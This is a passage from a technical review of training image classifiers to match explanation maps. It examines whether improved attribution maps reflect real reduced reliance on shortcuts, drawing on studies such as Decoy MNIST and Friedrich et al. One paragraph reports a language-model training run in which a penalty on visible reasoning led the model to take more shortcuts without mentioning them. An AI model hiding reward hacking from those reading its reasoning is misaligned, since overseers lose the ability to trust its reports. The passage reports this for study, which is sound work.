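Training could arrive at such a function quite easily, as a comparison with two simpler models shows:

| Model | Squared gradient in $b$ | Object's share of the gradient map at (1,1) | Drop in score when the shortcut is deleted |
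|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2a + 0.8b$ | 0.64 | 20% | 0.8 |
| $0.2a + 0.8(3b^2-2b^3)$ | 0 | 100% | 0.8 |
| $a$ | 0 | 100% | 0 |

If the shortcut appears in exactly those training pictures that contain the object, all three models score 1 for pictures with the object and 0 for the others. If ordinary training produces the straight-line model in the top row, adding the penalty could turn it into either of the other two. The curved model gives the same output as the straight-line model for all four possible inputs, whereas $a$ does not depend on the shortcut at all. Both have the same prediction loss, the same explanation loss and the same share of the map on the object. Only a picture with one feature but not the other can reveal the difference. Given the shortcut without the object, the curved model still scores 0.8.

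RISE uses such pictures. With a keep probability of 1/2, the curved model's average score is 0.9 when the shortcut is visible and 0.6 when the object is visible. Subtracting the average over all masks, 0.5, leaves 0.4 for the shortcut and 0.1 for the object, the correct ratio of four to one. For the model $a$, the same subtraction leaves 0 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the object.

Integrated gradients also give the right answer. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of feature $i$ as

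$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt,$$

where $x$ is the input and $x'$ is a baseline, here the picture with neither feature. Along the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1), the shortcut gets $\int_0^1 4.8\,t(1-t)\,dt = 0.8$ and the object gets 0.2. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that these attributions always add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property they call completeness.

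Integrated gradients are closely related to the training explainer because they consist entirely of derivatives, yet they can detect the fault because they include derivatives at intermediate values of $b$, where the curve is steep. Another related method, which multiplies each gradient by the input value, misses the fault because it gives the shortcut $1 \times 0 = 0$. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) describes this weakness, which plain gradients share, as the well-known problem of gradient saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with an even simpler network, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although removing the feature would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

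The penalty fails in the example because $b$ never takes a value between 0 and 1. If the training pictures showed the shortcut at every strength from invisible to fully visible, in equal proportions, the average squared gradient in $b$ would be 0.768 for the curved model and 0.64 for the straight-line one. No function that rises by 0.8 over that range can have an average squared gradient below 0.64, so lowering the penalty further would require a smaller rise, which means less reliance on the shortcut. Real shortcuts such as the metal token are usually either present or absent, so a model can still lower the penalty without relying on them less.

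### The same problem in real networks

Rieger and colleagues report two results that fit the example. They gave each digit in a training set its own colour, then inverted the colours in the test set. An ordinary network got only 0.2% of the test images right, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it classified by colour. Adding a penalty on squared input gradients left accuracy at 0.2%. Their own method reached 31.0% by penalising the contribution of single pixels, which can show colour but not shape. It measures that contribution with contextual decomposition, which splits the score into the part due to a chosen group of pixels and the rest. On Decoy MNIST, however, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%.

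In Decoy MNIST, the grey square is in a corner, away from the digit, so people can mark it as irrelevant. In the colour task, the colour covers the same pixels as the digit, so a map that highlights the digit perfectly is consistent with the network using either colour or shape. The results for the colour experiment include accuracy but not gradient maps, so it is unclear whether the penalty lowered the gradients without changing the network's reliance on colour or failed to lower them at all. Expected gradients, a training explainer related to integrated gradients, uses derivatives from more places but still did not solve the task. It reached only 10.0% accuracy, and only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network give a constant answer.

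A Grad-CAM map can also change while the diagnosis still depends on the same evidence, but in a different way. With global average pooling and a single final layer, the class score is linear in the last feature maps, so the flat curve in the example can't arise at that stage. But positions in those maps also respond to pixels some distance away. Training could therefore lead the network to carry information about a token at the edge of the chest to positions over the lungs. The map would then highlight the lungs while the diagnosis still depended on the token.

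Losses that use only the map for the correct class can also miss a model's reliance on the token. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, point out that in a two-class task, the difference between the class scores decides the label. Suppose "pneumonia" scores 1 because of the lungs, and "healthy" scores 0 with the token but 2 without it. The map for "pneumonia" shows only the lungs, yet removing the token changes the diagnosis to "healthy".

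Piland's team tried training on the difference between the two classes' maps instead. AUC rose from 0.602 to 0.651 for detecting synthetic faces but fell from 0.866 to 0.857 for chest X-rays and from 0.786 to 0.770 for detecting fake irises, where results varied widely between runs. Fixing a known gap in the loss therefore does not reliably produce a better model. Piland's team and *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) both describe how researchers have deliberately altered attribution maps while the models' behaviour stayed much the same.

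These examples show that a map can improve without a change in reliance, but not how often ordinary training has this result. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty clearly did change reliance. Dembinsky and colleagues relate the risk to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Whether training changes reliance or only the map presumably depends on how easily the network can learn from the right evidence and how much the map can change if it doesn't. A score from the training explainer gives no information about either factor.

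Something similar has happened with language models, whose written reasoning people read as an account of how the model reached its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The run was small and not part of any production model.

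### Degrees of independence

A second test adds more when it has less in common with the training explainer. A variant of the same method differs least from it, but takes little computation and sometimes works, as integrated gradients do in the two-feature example. A variant can also add nothing. For example, a team that trained a ResNet on Grad-CAM and checked it with HiResCAM would compute the same score twice, because the averaging that distinguishes the two methods makes no difference in a ResNet.

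An explainer from a different family is a more demanding check. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control because RISE needs neither gradients nor internal activations. If training changed the model's derivatives, this affects a RISE map only if training also changed the outputs for masked images. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applies a related principle to text. If a bias came only from the model, every attribution method would show it for that model, so a bias that appears in just one method must come at least partly from the method.

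A method from a different family can still miss the same fault. Suppose an X-ray has the same token in two corners, and either one is enough for a full score. As with the redundant ear and tail, the gradients are zero, but RISE finds both tokens. Occlusion, like the gradients, misses both, because it hides only one place at a time and the other token keeps the score up. It helps to check which inputs a method tries and whether any of them would reveal the suspected fault.

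A test can distort a comparison by resembling one of the explainers, even when nobody has trained on maps. Ju and colleagues compared three explainers on a sentiment classifier, using tests that alter the words each explainer ranks as most important and record how the prediction changes. To score words, leave-one-out deletes them, Marg averages over likely replacements, and HEDGE substitutes padding. Leave-one-out came first when the test deleted words, with an average drop in probability of 0.541, against 0.477 for Marg and 0.466 for HEDGE. Marg came first when the test replaced words, and HEDGE came first when it used padding. Ju and colleagues conclude that such a test is itself an attribution method and measures similarity between two methods instead of faithfulness. This conclusion seems too strong because the test records real changes in output, but the experiment does show that no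 single way of removing words is neutral.

The most independent tests use no attribution map. They change the input and record the effect on the answer. One such test randomizes the grey squares in the Decoy MNIST test set. In another, Ju and colleagues took a model that answers multiple-choice questions about a passage with 65.7% accuracy and replaced each question with an empty string. The model still gave the same answer 64.0% of the time. An empty question is an unnatural input, but the result is hard to reconcile with the model relying mainly on the question. Because the test used no attribution method, a flaw in one could not have produced the result.

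The drawback is that someone has to think of the cue first. A test with random squares cannot reveal a metal token that nobody has noticed, but a RISE map might. A project with enough computing power therefore has reason to collect both kinds of evidence.

Independent tests also have errors. Sundararajan and colleagues found that none of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished between three possible causes of a bad result: unnatural altered inputs, errors in the model and errors in the explainer, so they turned to axioms such as completeness. A poor RISE score after training on Grad-CAM could therefore come from errors in RISE. Independence helps because the test's errors have different causes from the training explainer's, and because training has not directly optimized the test's score.

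### How a test loses its independence

A team that trains on Grad-CAM and evaluates with RISE can still lose most of the benefit of a separate evaluation method if it uses RISE scores to choose the model. Suppose training saves 20 versions that rely on the shortcut equally. Each has a true RISE mass share of 0.50, and the measured values vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 20 will score about 0.54 on average, and the apparent improvement is only measurement noise. Choosing $\lambda$ by the RISE score has the same effect.

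Measuring the chosen version again on new images with new masks removes the gain that came from luck. It does not help if some versions have better RISE maps for reasons unrelated to reliance, for instance because they respond differently to patches of average colour. Choosing by RISE favours those versions, and their advantage carries over to new images. Once RISE has been used to choose the model, it no longer counts as a held-out explainer, even though it was never part of the loss, and a different test is needed.

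Training on masked images can cause a similar loss. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, go furthest by training on the evaluation itself. In order of attribution, the insertion test adds pixels to a blank image, and the deletion test removes them from the full image. If the map is faithful, the class probability should rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion. Choosing the top pixels is an all-or-nothing step with no useful derivative, so they replace it with a smooth blend of the original pixel and the fill value. They then fine-tune the classifier to improve both scores, using the same explainer and fill value in the loss and in the evaluation.

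The scores improved significantly, and accuracy held up. The training is meant to change the model so that existing explainers describe it better, and it may have done so. But the network could instead have learned how to respond to images with patches of the fill value, which don't occur in ordinary photographs. In that case, its attribution maps for ordinary photographs might be no more faithful than before. Repeating the tests with a blurred or noisy fill would give some indication of which happened.

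Training can include some masked images, and Qiu and colleagues' objection that such images are unfamiliar to the network then applies less. Masks in training reduce the evaluation's independence mainly when they follow the reference region or the attribution map, because the network is then trained to give the response that raises its test score. Hiding random areas for both guided and unguided models avoids this. Evaluating with at least one fill value not used in training is a further safeguard.

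Changing the explainer also does not correct a bad reference region, because the new explanations are scored against the same region. If the outline of the lungs includes part of the token, a model that relies on the token can score well with both Grad-CAM and RISE. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased target explanations will produce a wrong and biased model.

### What the training explainer's score is still good for

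A team that trains for a property should still measure that property directly, on images it did not use in training, because otherwise it can't tell whether training achieved the objective. In the colour experiment, this measurement would have helped explain why accuracy stayed at 0.2%. If the squared gradients had fallen to almost nothing, the penalty would have worked as designed and the premise behind it would have been wrong. If the gradients had hardly changed, the more likely cause would be a badly chosen $\lambda$ or an optimisation problem, and the result would not be evidence against the premise.

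Successful training can also be evidence for an explainer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that one way to validate an attribution method is to check whether training on it steers a model away from known confounders, but that faithfulness tests are still needed afterwards. The 99.0% on Decoy MNIST is such evidence for input gradients, at least for shortcuts that are separate from the object.

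The two kinds of score are most informative when compared on the same images and reference regions. For Ferreira and colleagues' sentiment classifier, the large rise in the attention weights' score rules out failed training as the reason the DecompX score did not change.

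## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Nobody knows how much a given network relies on a real shortcut such as the metal token, so when two explainers disagree, nobody can say which is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a shortcut to the images. They then know where it is and how well it predicts the label. If they assign it at random in the test images, a network that relies on it will make mistakes, and the drop in accuracy measures that reliance without an attribution map. Researchers can then check the maps against this measurement.

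An experiment with a planted shortcut needs two networks for comparison. An ordinary network, trained on data with the shortcut, must rely on it, because otherwise there is nothing to correct. A second network, trained without the shortcut, shows how much accuracy a perfect correction could restore. Ross and colleagues' Decoy MNIST provides both comparisons, and later studies use versions of it to score the same networks with several explainers.

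### Six training methods and three explainers

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six ways of correcting a network that relies on a shortcut. Five of them add an explanation loss:

- Ross and colleagues' penalty on input gradients.
- The same kind of penalty on Grad-CAM maps.
- A penalty on input gradients multiplied by influence functions, which estimate how a change to a training image would change the trained network.
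- Rieger and colleagues' penalty on contextual decomposition.
- HINT, which trains Grad-CAM maps to match the object.

The sixth method, counterexamples, has no explanation loss. For each training image, it adds a copy in which random values replace the shortcut's pixels.

The main experiments used 28 × 28 images of digits (Decoy MNIST) and of clothing (Decoy Fashion-MNIST), with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in each set. Each image has a grey square of 4 × 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner. As in Ross and colleagues' version, the square's shade reveals the label only in the training images. An ordinary network with two convolutional layers classified 78.9% of the digits and 58.3% of the clothes correctly. Without the squares, the same design reached 98.8% and 89.1%.

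To score the maps, Friedrich and colleagues introduce a "wrong reason" score. They set the negative values of a map to zero, rescale the rest to lie between 0 and 1, and count how much of the shortcut the map highlights:

$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{\sum_i b_i M_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

Here $M_i$ is 1 for the pixels of the square and 0 elsewhere, and $b_i$ is 1 if the map's value at pixel $i$ exceeds a threshold, such as the average over all the test maps. If 4 of the square's 16 pixels exceed the threshold, the score is 25%. A lower score is better. The denominator is the size of the square, whereas the mass share divides by the total of the map. A map that highlights the whole image evenly would score 100%, although only 2% of its mass lies on the square.

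The table gives the average results on the digits over five runs, in per cent. The last three columns are wrong-reason scores. (The paper abbreviates input gradients as IG, which elsewhere usually means integrated gradients.)

| Training method | Test accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.9 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
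| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

Each penalty had the largest effect on the explainer used in training, which Friedrich and colleagues describe as overfitting to that explainer. Judged only by input gradients, the first penalty would appear to have removed all highlighting of the square, but Grad-CAM and LIME still highlight part of it.

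But the scores from the other explainers also fell, by between 44% and 66%. Neither loss included LIME, which hides regions of the image instead of taking derivatives. LIME's lower scores, together with the recovery in accuracy, are good evidence that the networks came to rely less on the squares.

The remaining 13.3 and 32.1 may not reflect leftover reliance, although *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023), a follow-up on the same networks, interprets such scores that way. The network in the counterexamples row never trained on a map, and its accuracy shows that random squares hardly affect its answers, yet it scores 14.7 with Grad-CAM and 36.9 with LIME. These values are probably close to what the two explainers give for any network that ignores the square. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, and LIME assigns one value to a whole region, so some of the square's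 pixels will exceed the threshold whatever the network does. By this standard, the penalty on input gradients removed as much reliance as the counterexamples did.

Scores from the explainers used in training also make the improvement look larger than it is, as a comparison with the counterexamples network shows. Input gradients score 7.3 for that network and 0.0 for the network trained with a penalty on input gradients. Grad-CAM scores 14.7 for the counterexamples network and 1.5 for the network trained with a penalty on Grad-CAM. The counterexamples network already ignores the square, and the further drop below its scores came with no matching gain in accuracy.

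The clothing images separate the methods more clearly, because some of the corrections only partly worked:

| Training method | Test accuracy | LIME | Input gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on input gradients | 89.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 24.2 |
| Counterexamples | 87.7 | 31.1 | 8.1 | 24.4 |
| Influence functions | 87.6 | 34.9 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 78.6 | 38.1 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
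| Contextual decomposition | 76.7 | 40.2 | 15.9 | 39.1 |
| Ordinary training | 58.3 | 57.6 | 25.0 | 34.8 |
| HINT | 58.2 | 51.4 | 29.4 | 27.8 |

Grad-CAM gives by far its best score to the network trained with a penalty on Grad-CAM, which recovered only about two thirds of the lost accuracy. LIME, the only one of the three methods not used in any training loss, ranks the networks almost exactly as accuracy does, swapping only the last two, whose accuracies differ by 0.1 points. The rank correlation with accuracy (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) is 0.96 for LIME, 0.86 for input gradients and 0.54 for Grad-CAM. This is the kind of advantage one would hope for from an explainer held out of training, but the comparison covers only seven networks, and some of the LIME scores vary by several points between runs. The digits results cannot confirm the pattern, because all six corrected networks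 reached similar accuracies there (96.6% to 99.1%).

The follow-up by Friedrich and colleagues adds integrated gradients as a fourth explainer. On the digits, the integrated gradients score fell from 41.3 to 0.0 with the penalty on input gradients, and was 19.0 for the network trained with counterexamples. Integrated gradients, which are closely related to the input gradients used in training, therefore exaggerated the penalty's effect as input gradients did.

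Friedrich and colleagues also penalised several explainers at once. With penalties on both input gradients and Grad-CAM, the scores on the digits were 0.0 for input gradients, 3.1 for Grad-CAM, 2.2 for integrated gradients and 29.6 for LIME. They recommend such combinations because the maps look better across explainers. However, accuracy was 98.1%, slightly below the 98.8% with the input-gradient penalty alone, so the better maps did not come with better behaviour. Adding an explainer to the loss also means it can no longer serve as an independent check in the evaluation.

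### HINT: a better map and the same accuracy

The HINT results on the clothing images come closest to showing an explanation map improve without a change in the network's reliance on the shortcut. HINT uses Grad-CAM as its training explainer, and the Grad-CAM score improved from 34.8 ± 1.4 to 27.8 ± 2.9 (mean ± standard deviation over five runs). Accuracy went from 58.3 ± 2.5 to 58.2 ± 2.3, so the network depended on the squares as much as before. The input-gradient score got worse, rising from 25.0 ± 1.9 to 29.4 ± 3.3.

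The improvement in Grad-CAM is probably too large to come from variation between runs alone. The rise in input gradients is less certain because the two ranges overlap. LIME improved slightly, from 57.6 ± 0.8 to 51.4 ± 3.5, so the score from a held-out explainer can also improve a little when accuracy does not.

On the digits, by contrast, HINT raised accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%, while the Grad-CAM score got worse, from 38.7 ± 4.6 to 46.8 ± 1.1. The training explainer's score was therefore not a reliable sign of whether the correction had worked in either experiment. Part of the reason is that HINT's loss concerns how well the attribution matches the object. As written, the loss also counts attribution on the square, but the square covers only 16 of the 784 pixels.

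Friedrich and colleagues suspect that HINT failed on the clothes because rewarding attention to the right region doesn't force a network to stop using the wrong one. They may be right, but two details of the experiment complicate this explanation. They used $\lambda = 1000$ for the digits and $\lambda = 0.1$ for the clothes, so the explanation loss had far less weight where HINT failed. And when they gave HINT masks that covered only half of the relevant region, accuracy on the clothes rose by 21 points. If incomplete masks can correct the network, rewarding attention to the right region can work, and the failure with complete masks may be a problem of optimisation.

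### Skin lesions

Friedrich and colleagues also tested the six methods on a shortcut already present in the data. In the ISIC 2019 collection of skin photographs, some benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them, so a network can learn to associate patches with benign lesions. The team used about 21,000 images from the collection, trained VGG-16 networks on 80% of them, and removed the images with patches from the main test set.

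Most of the maps improved, but no method improved accuracy. With a penalty on Grad-CAM, the wrong-reason score fell from 35.2 to 0.9 for Grad-CAM, from 33.2 to 11.9 for input gradients and from 63.6 to 34.7 for LIME, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%.

This looks like another case in which the attribution maps improved but the network relied on the shortcut as much as before, though the accuracy test was too weak to show it. The random squares in Decoy MNIST point to wrong labels, whereas a test set without patches only removes the shortcut, which may barely lower the accuracy of a network that uses it. Pasting patches next to malignant lesions would have been a stronger test.

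A second test set kept the same malignant images but used benign images with patches. The ordinary network classified 93.0% of this set correctly, 4.6 points more than without patches. Friedrich and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that networks still use the patches to some extent. The gap was 3.9 points after the penalty on Grad-CAM and 6.1 points after the penalty on input gradients, although the network with the input-gradient penalty scored better than the ordinary one with all three explainers. Benign images with patches may be easier to classify for other reasons, so the gap is only a rough measure of reliance on the patches.

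Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the better maps prove the methods are useful even without a gain in accuracy. The maps are evidence of plausibility, and the agreement among three explainers makes a real change more likely. It is still unclear whether the diagnosis came to depend less on the patches.

After the penalty on the patches, one Grad-CAM map was useful in another way because it highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, a possible shortcut that nobody had marked. Networks may have used the corners all along, or the penalty may have pushed this one towards them.

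### Training with arbitrary masks

Higher accuracy on images with randomised squares shows that a network relies less on the squares, but the information in the masks may not be the cause. To check, Friedrich and colleagues replaced the masks with small rectangles at the top or bottom edge of the image, covering neither the digit nor the square. Training with these masks should not affect accuracy.

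With arbitrary masks, the change in accuracy on the digits was within the variation between runs for most methods. The exception was the penalty on contextual decomposition, which raised accuracy by 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones. On the clothes, it raised accuracy by 12.2 points with arbitrary masks and 18.4 with correct ones. The correct masks therefore added almost nothing on the digits, and most of the gain must have come from another effect of the loss, perhaps a general restraint on the network. With influence functions, arbitrary masks lowered accuracy by 22.1 points on the digits and 37.3 on the clothes, probably because training sometimes produced a network that only guessed.

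The penalty on input gradients did well in this check. Correct masks produced a gain of 19.9 points, compared with 3.3 ± 6.4 from arbitrary ones. The penalty needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the squares, and it could also correct a network that had already trained on the shortcut for 50 rounds.

All of these accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because Friedrich and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the randomised test set. A team facing a real shortcut usually has no such test set.

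### From small images to photographs

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, extended this work to larger images. They trained ResNet-50 networks on PASCAL VOC and COCO photographs annotated with boxes around the objects, and proposed using the mass share as the loss. They conclude that guidance improves the localisation of "the optimized attribution method", so they scored the same attribution method they had used in training.

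Their evidence about reliance comes from Waterbirds-100, a dataset with a planted shortcut, made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. In the training images, all waterbirds are on water and all landbirds are on land, but in the test images the pairings are random. With boxes for only 1% of the training images, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%. Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in a paper that adds *A Reproducibility Study* to the original title, and found a similar rise from 40.5% to 55.0% in single runs.

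Rao and colleagues then reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the reference region was everything outside the box. Accuracy on the hardest group rose again, from 56.6% to 62.8%. Opposite guidance on the same images therefore improved accuracy on the opposite task, which suggests that the networks used the information in the boxes. However, the guided network's 56.1% in the original task is not far above guessing between two classes, so it still relied heavily on the background.

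Sauter and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.82 between box size and mass share on COCO images. Much of the difference in score between images therefore comes from object size.

### Patches, backgrounds and colour casts

The squares in Decoy MNIST are small and never overlap the digit, which makes them easy to mark. Dembinsky and colleagues test whether guidance also works for shortcuts that are harder to separate from the object. Their images show a piece of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, randomly resized, rotated and placed on a photograph from CIFAR-10. They plant one of three shortcuts:

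- a coloured square in the upper-left corner,
- a background whose subject goes with the class of the clothing,
- a colour cast over the whole image.

The shortcut matches the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. One test set keeps the same rate, and the other assigns the shortcut at random, so it matches the label in 10% of the images.

They compare four objectives, which they take from an earlier method called VisFIS. Two of them train on masked images:

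- *Sufficiency* trains the network to classify the object alone on a plain background of the average colour.
- *Uncertainty* trains it to give equal probabilities to all the classes when something covers the object.

The other two are losses on the attribution map, with input gradients as the training explainer:

- *Invariance* penalises the share of attribution outside the object.
- *Alignment* compares the map with the object's outline.

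The study tests whether each objective improves accuracy when the shortcut no longer predicts the label, makes the network rely more on the object and less on the shortcut, and makes the maps more plausible and more faithful. The main results are for a ResNet-18. Results were broadly similar for a vision transformer, a network built on attention instead of convolution.

### Accuracy and reliance

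Training on masked images improved accuracy on the randomised test set by up to 4.8 points on average. The explanation losses on the maps improved it by at most 1.6 points on average, although they raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points. These losses had enough weight to take effect, since Dembinsky and colleagues report that even small values of $\lambda$ changed the optimised maps and that larger values added little.

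The gains were largest where the shortcut was strongest and negligible on images without a shortcut. Sufficiency worked best for the coloured squares and for backgrounds that matched the label in most images. It helped less with the colour cast, because cutting out the object doesn't remove the tint. Improvements on the randomised images often came with lower accuracy on images where the shortcut still predicted the label, as expected when a network stops using a cue that helps there.

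The losses on maps brought only small gains, but the penalty on input gradients restored accuracy completely in Decoy MNIST. One possible reason is that Dembinsky's team rescale each map to add up to 1. Suppose the gradients add up to 6 on the object and 4 on the shortcut, so 40% of the attribution is outside the object. If training raises the gradients on the object to 36, the outside share falls to 10% while the gradients on the shortcut stay at 4. Ross and colleagues' penalty acts on the size of the gradients, so this change would not lower it. The studies also differ in how reliable the shortcut is and how heavily the loss is weighted. In Decoy MNIST the square always reveals the label, and Friedrich's $\lambda$ for this penalty was 10 or 100, whereas Dembinsky's was never above 1.

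According to the main text, Dembinsky and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for each objective by accuracy on the randomised test set, but an appendix says they used validation data. If they used the test set, the reported gains are probably too high, because the best of five noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true value. The true gain from the losses on maps would then probably be below 1.6 points, which would widen the contrast with the 14 points on the maps.

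The second question gets a separate test. Foreground-only images show the object on a background of the average colour. Shortcut-only images show just the square, the background without the object, or the tint, always matched to a class. The difference between the two accuracies is the foreground preference:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{foreground}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

A network that correctly classifies 70% of the foreground-only images and 40% of the shortcut-only images has a preference of 30 points. The preference can rise even when both accuracies fall, so the study reports the two accuracies separately.

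Ordinary networks relied mainly on the coloured square even when it matched only half the labels. They relied mainly on backgrounds and colour casts only when these matched the labels at high rates. Among the single objectives, Sufficiency shifted the networks towards the object most reliably. The losses on maps had smaller and less consistent effects.

These tests use no attribution map, but some overlap with particular training objectives. The foreground-only test uses the same kind of image that Sufficiency trains on, with the same plain background, so a high score there partly reflects training on such images. Uncertainty similarly overlaps with the shortcut-only test, because it trains networks to give uncertain predictions when the object is missing. Accuracy on the randomised test set is therefore stronger evidence for Sufficiency, because those images are complete.

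### Plausible and faithful maps

Dembinsky and colleagues score the maps with six explainers. Three are gradient-based: input gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 64 noisy copies of an image. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP are perturbation-based. (Neither this study nor Friedrich's includes RISE.)

The losses on attribution maps improved mass share the most, with similar patterns across the three gradient-based explainers. For input gradients, mass share is nearly the same as the training target. Mass share improved less, and less consistently, under the perturbation-based explainers (occlusion, LIME and SHAP), and these smaller gains better match the small gains in accuracy.

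Sufficiency improved plausibility only modestly, although it improved accuracy and reliance the most. Someone choosing between these networks by their maps alone would often choose the wrong one.

For faithfulness, the study removes 5% of the pixels at a time, replacing them with the average colour, and records whether the network keeps its original prediction. It does this once from the most to the least important pixels and once in the reverse order. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. The score is

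$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(s_i^{\text{least}} - s_i^{\text{most}}\big), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3,$$

where $s_i^{\text{most}}$ is 1 if the prediction survives $i$ steps of removing the most important pixels, $s_i^{\text{least}}$ is the same for the least important pixels, and both are 0 otherwise. The weights $w_i$ shrink quickly, so the first few steps matter most. (LIME and SHAP assign values to whole regions, so for them each step removes one region.)

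The losses on maps sometimes improved the faithfulness score for gradient-based explainers, but less reliably than they improved plausibility. Sufficiency often lowered the score. With backgrounds that matched 95% of the labels, Sufficiency improved both accuracy and foreground preference, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explainers.

The most puzzling result is for the coloured square at 95%, with all four objectives combined. Accuracy on the randomised images rose, the network relied more on the object and less on the square, and the maps moved to the object, but the faithfulness score fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps moved further towards the object than the network's behaviour did. This is possible, and would be a mild form of the failure that critics of explanation losses worry about.

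But the score can also fall when the map is perfect, because a whole object is harder to delete than a small shortcut. Suppose a network relies only on a square that covers less than 5% of the image. A faithful map ranks the square first, the prediction changes at the first step, and with $n = 20$ the score is about 5.5, the maximum. If a corrected network relies on the object instead, and still recognises it after losing the most important 15% of the pixels, the first three steps contribute nothing, and the score drops to about 2.9 even with a perfect ranking. Training on masked images could add to the effect by making the network more tolerant of missing pixels. Comparing the guided network's score with the best score that any ranking could achieve for it would help separate these explanations.

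## Accuracy on new data and with sham annotations

Accuracy is measured without an attribution map, so an explainer's errors cannot distort it. If a better map means that a network relies on better evidence, networks with better maps should also make fewer mistakes on data where the shortcut no longer works. This was roughly true with planted squares. Medical images and questions about photographs are harder cases, because people often can't outline the shortcut as a patch.

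### Better maps on shifted medical images

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) built three tasks in which a shortcut usually or always appears with one label in training and with the opposite label in testing. A network that relies entirely on the shortcut therefore does worse than guessing, with an AUC below 0.5.

They compared ordinary training of a ResNet-18 with five methods that use masks of the relevant region. Two of these have input gradients as the training explainer: Ross and colleagues' penalty, and GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask. The other three use no attribution map. They start from a copy of each image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled:

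- *Masked* trains on the shuffled copies alone.
- *ActDiff* trains on the full images and penalises differences between the network's internal representations of the full image and the copy.
- *Adversarial* trains a second network to tell the two representations apart, and trains the classifier to make them indistinguishable.

Viviano's team drew maps with input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. From each map, they kept the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the mask contains. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the kept pixels and the mask share divided by the area they cover together. If each has 100 pixels and they share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33.

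In the synthetic task, the network has to tell whether an image contains one cross or two. In the training images, the position of a small box in one of the bottom corners indicates the label, and the test images reverse that position. Ordinary training gave a test AUC of 0, so the network relied completely on the box. With GradMask and Ross's penalty, training was unstable and never reached the best AUC, but the networks no longer relied completely on the box, and their maps shifted away from it. In the paper's scatter plot of all the runs, IoU and AUC rose together. *Masked* was an exception, because it classified the test images well but its integrated gradients maps still highlighted the box. The network had never seen a box in training, so it may have responded to one without linking it to either label.

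The second task was to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the X-rays with the condition came from one collection (PadChest) and 10% from another (the National Institutes of Health), and the test set reversed these proportions. The mask was simply a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the two collections differ visibly. The table gives averages over ten runs:

| Training method | AUC | IoU, input gradients | IoU, integrated gradients | IoU, occlusion |
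|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ross's penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

GradMask and ActDiff improved both the maps and the AUC, but *Masked* had the highest AUC, and its maps were about as poor as the ordinary network's. The gains in AUC were at most 0.07, and the ordinary network's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, so this task is weak evidence on whether better maps go with higher AUC.

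The third task, detecting pneumonia, gives a clearer result. The shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front), and the masks were boxes drawn around the signs of disease.

| Training method | AUC | IoU, input gradients | IoU, integrated gradients | IoU, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
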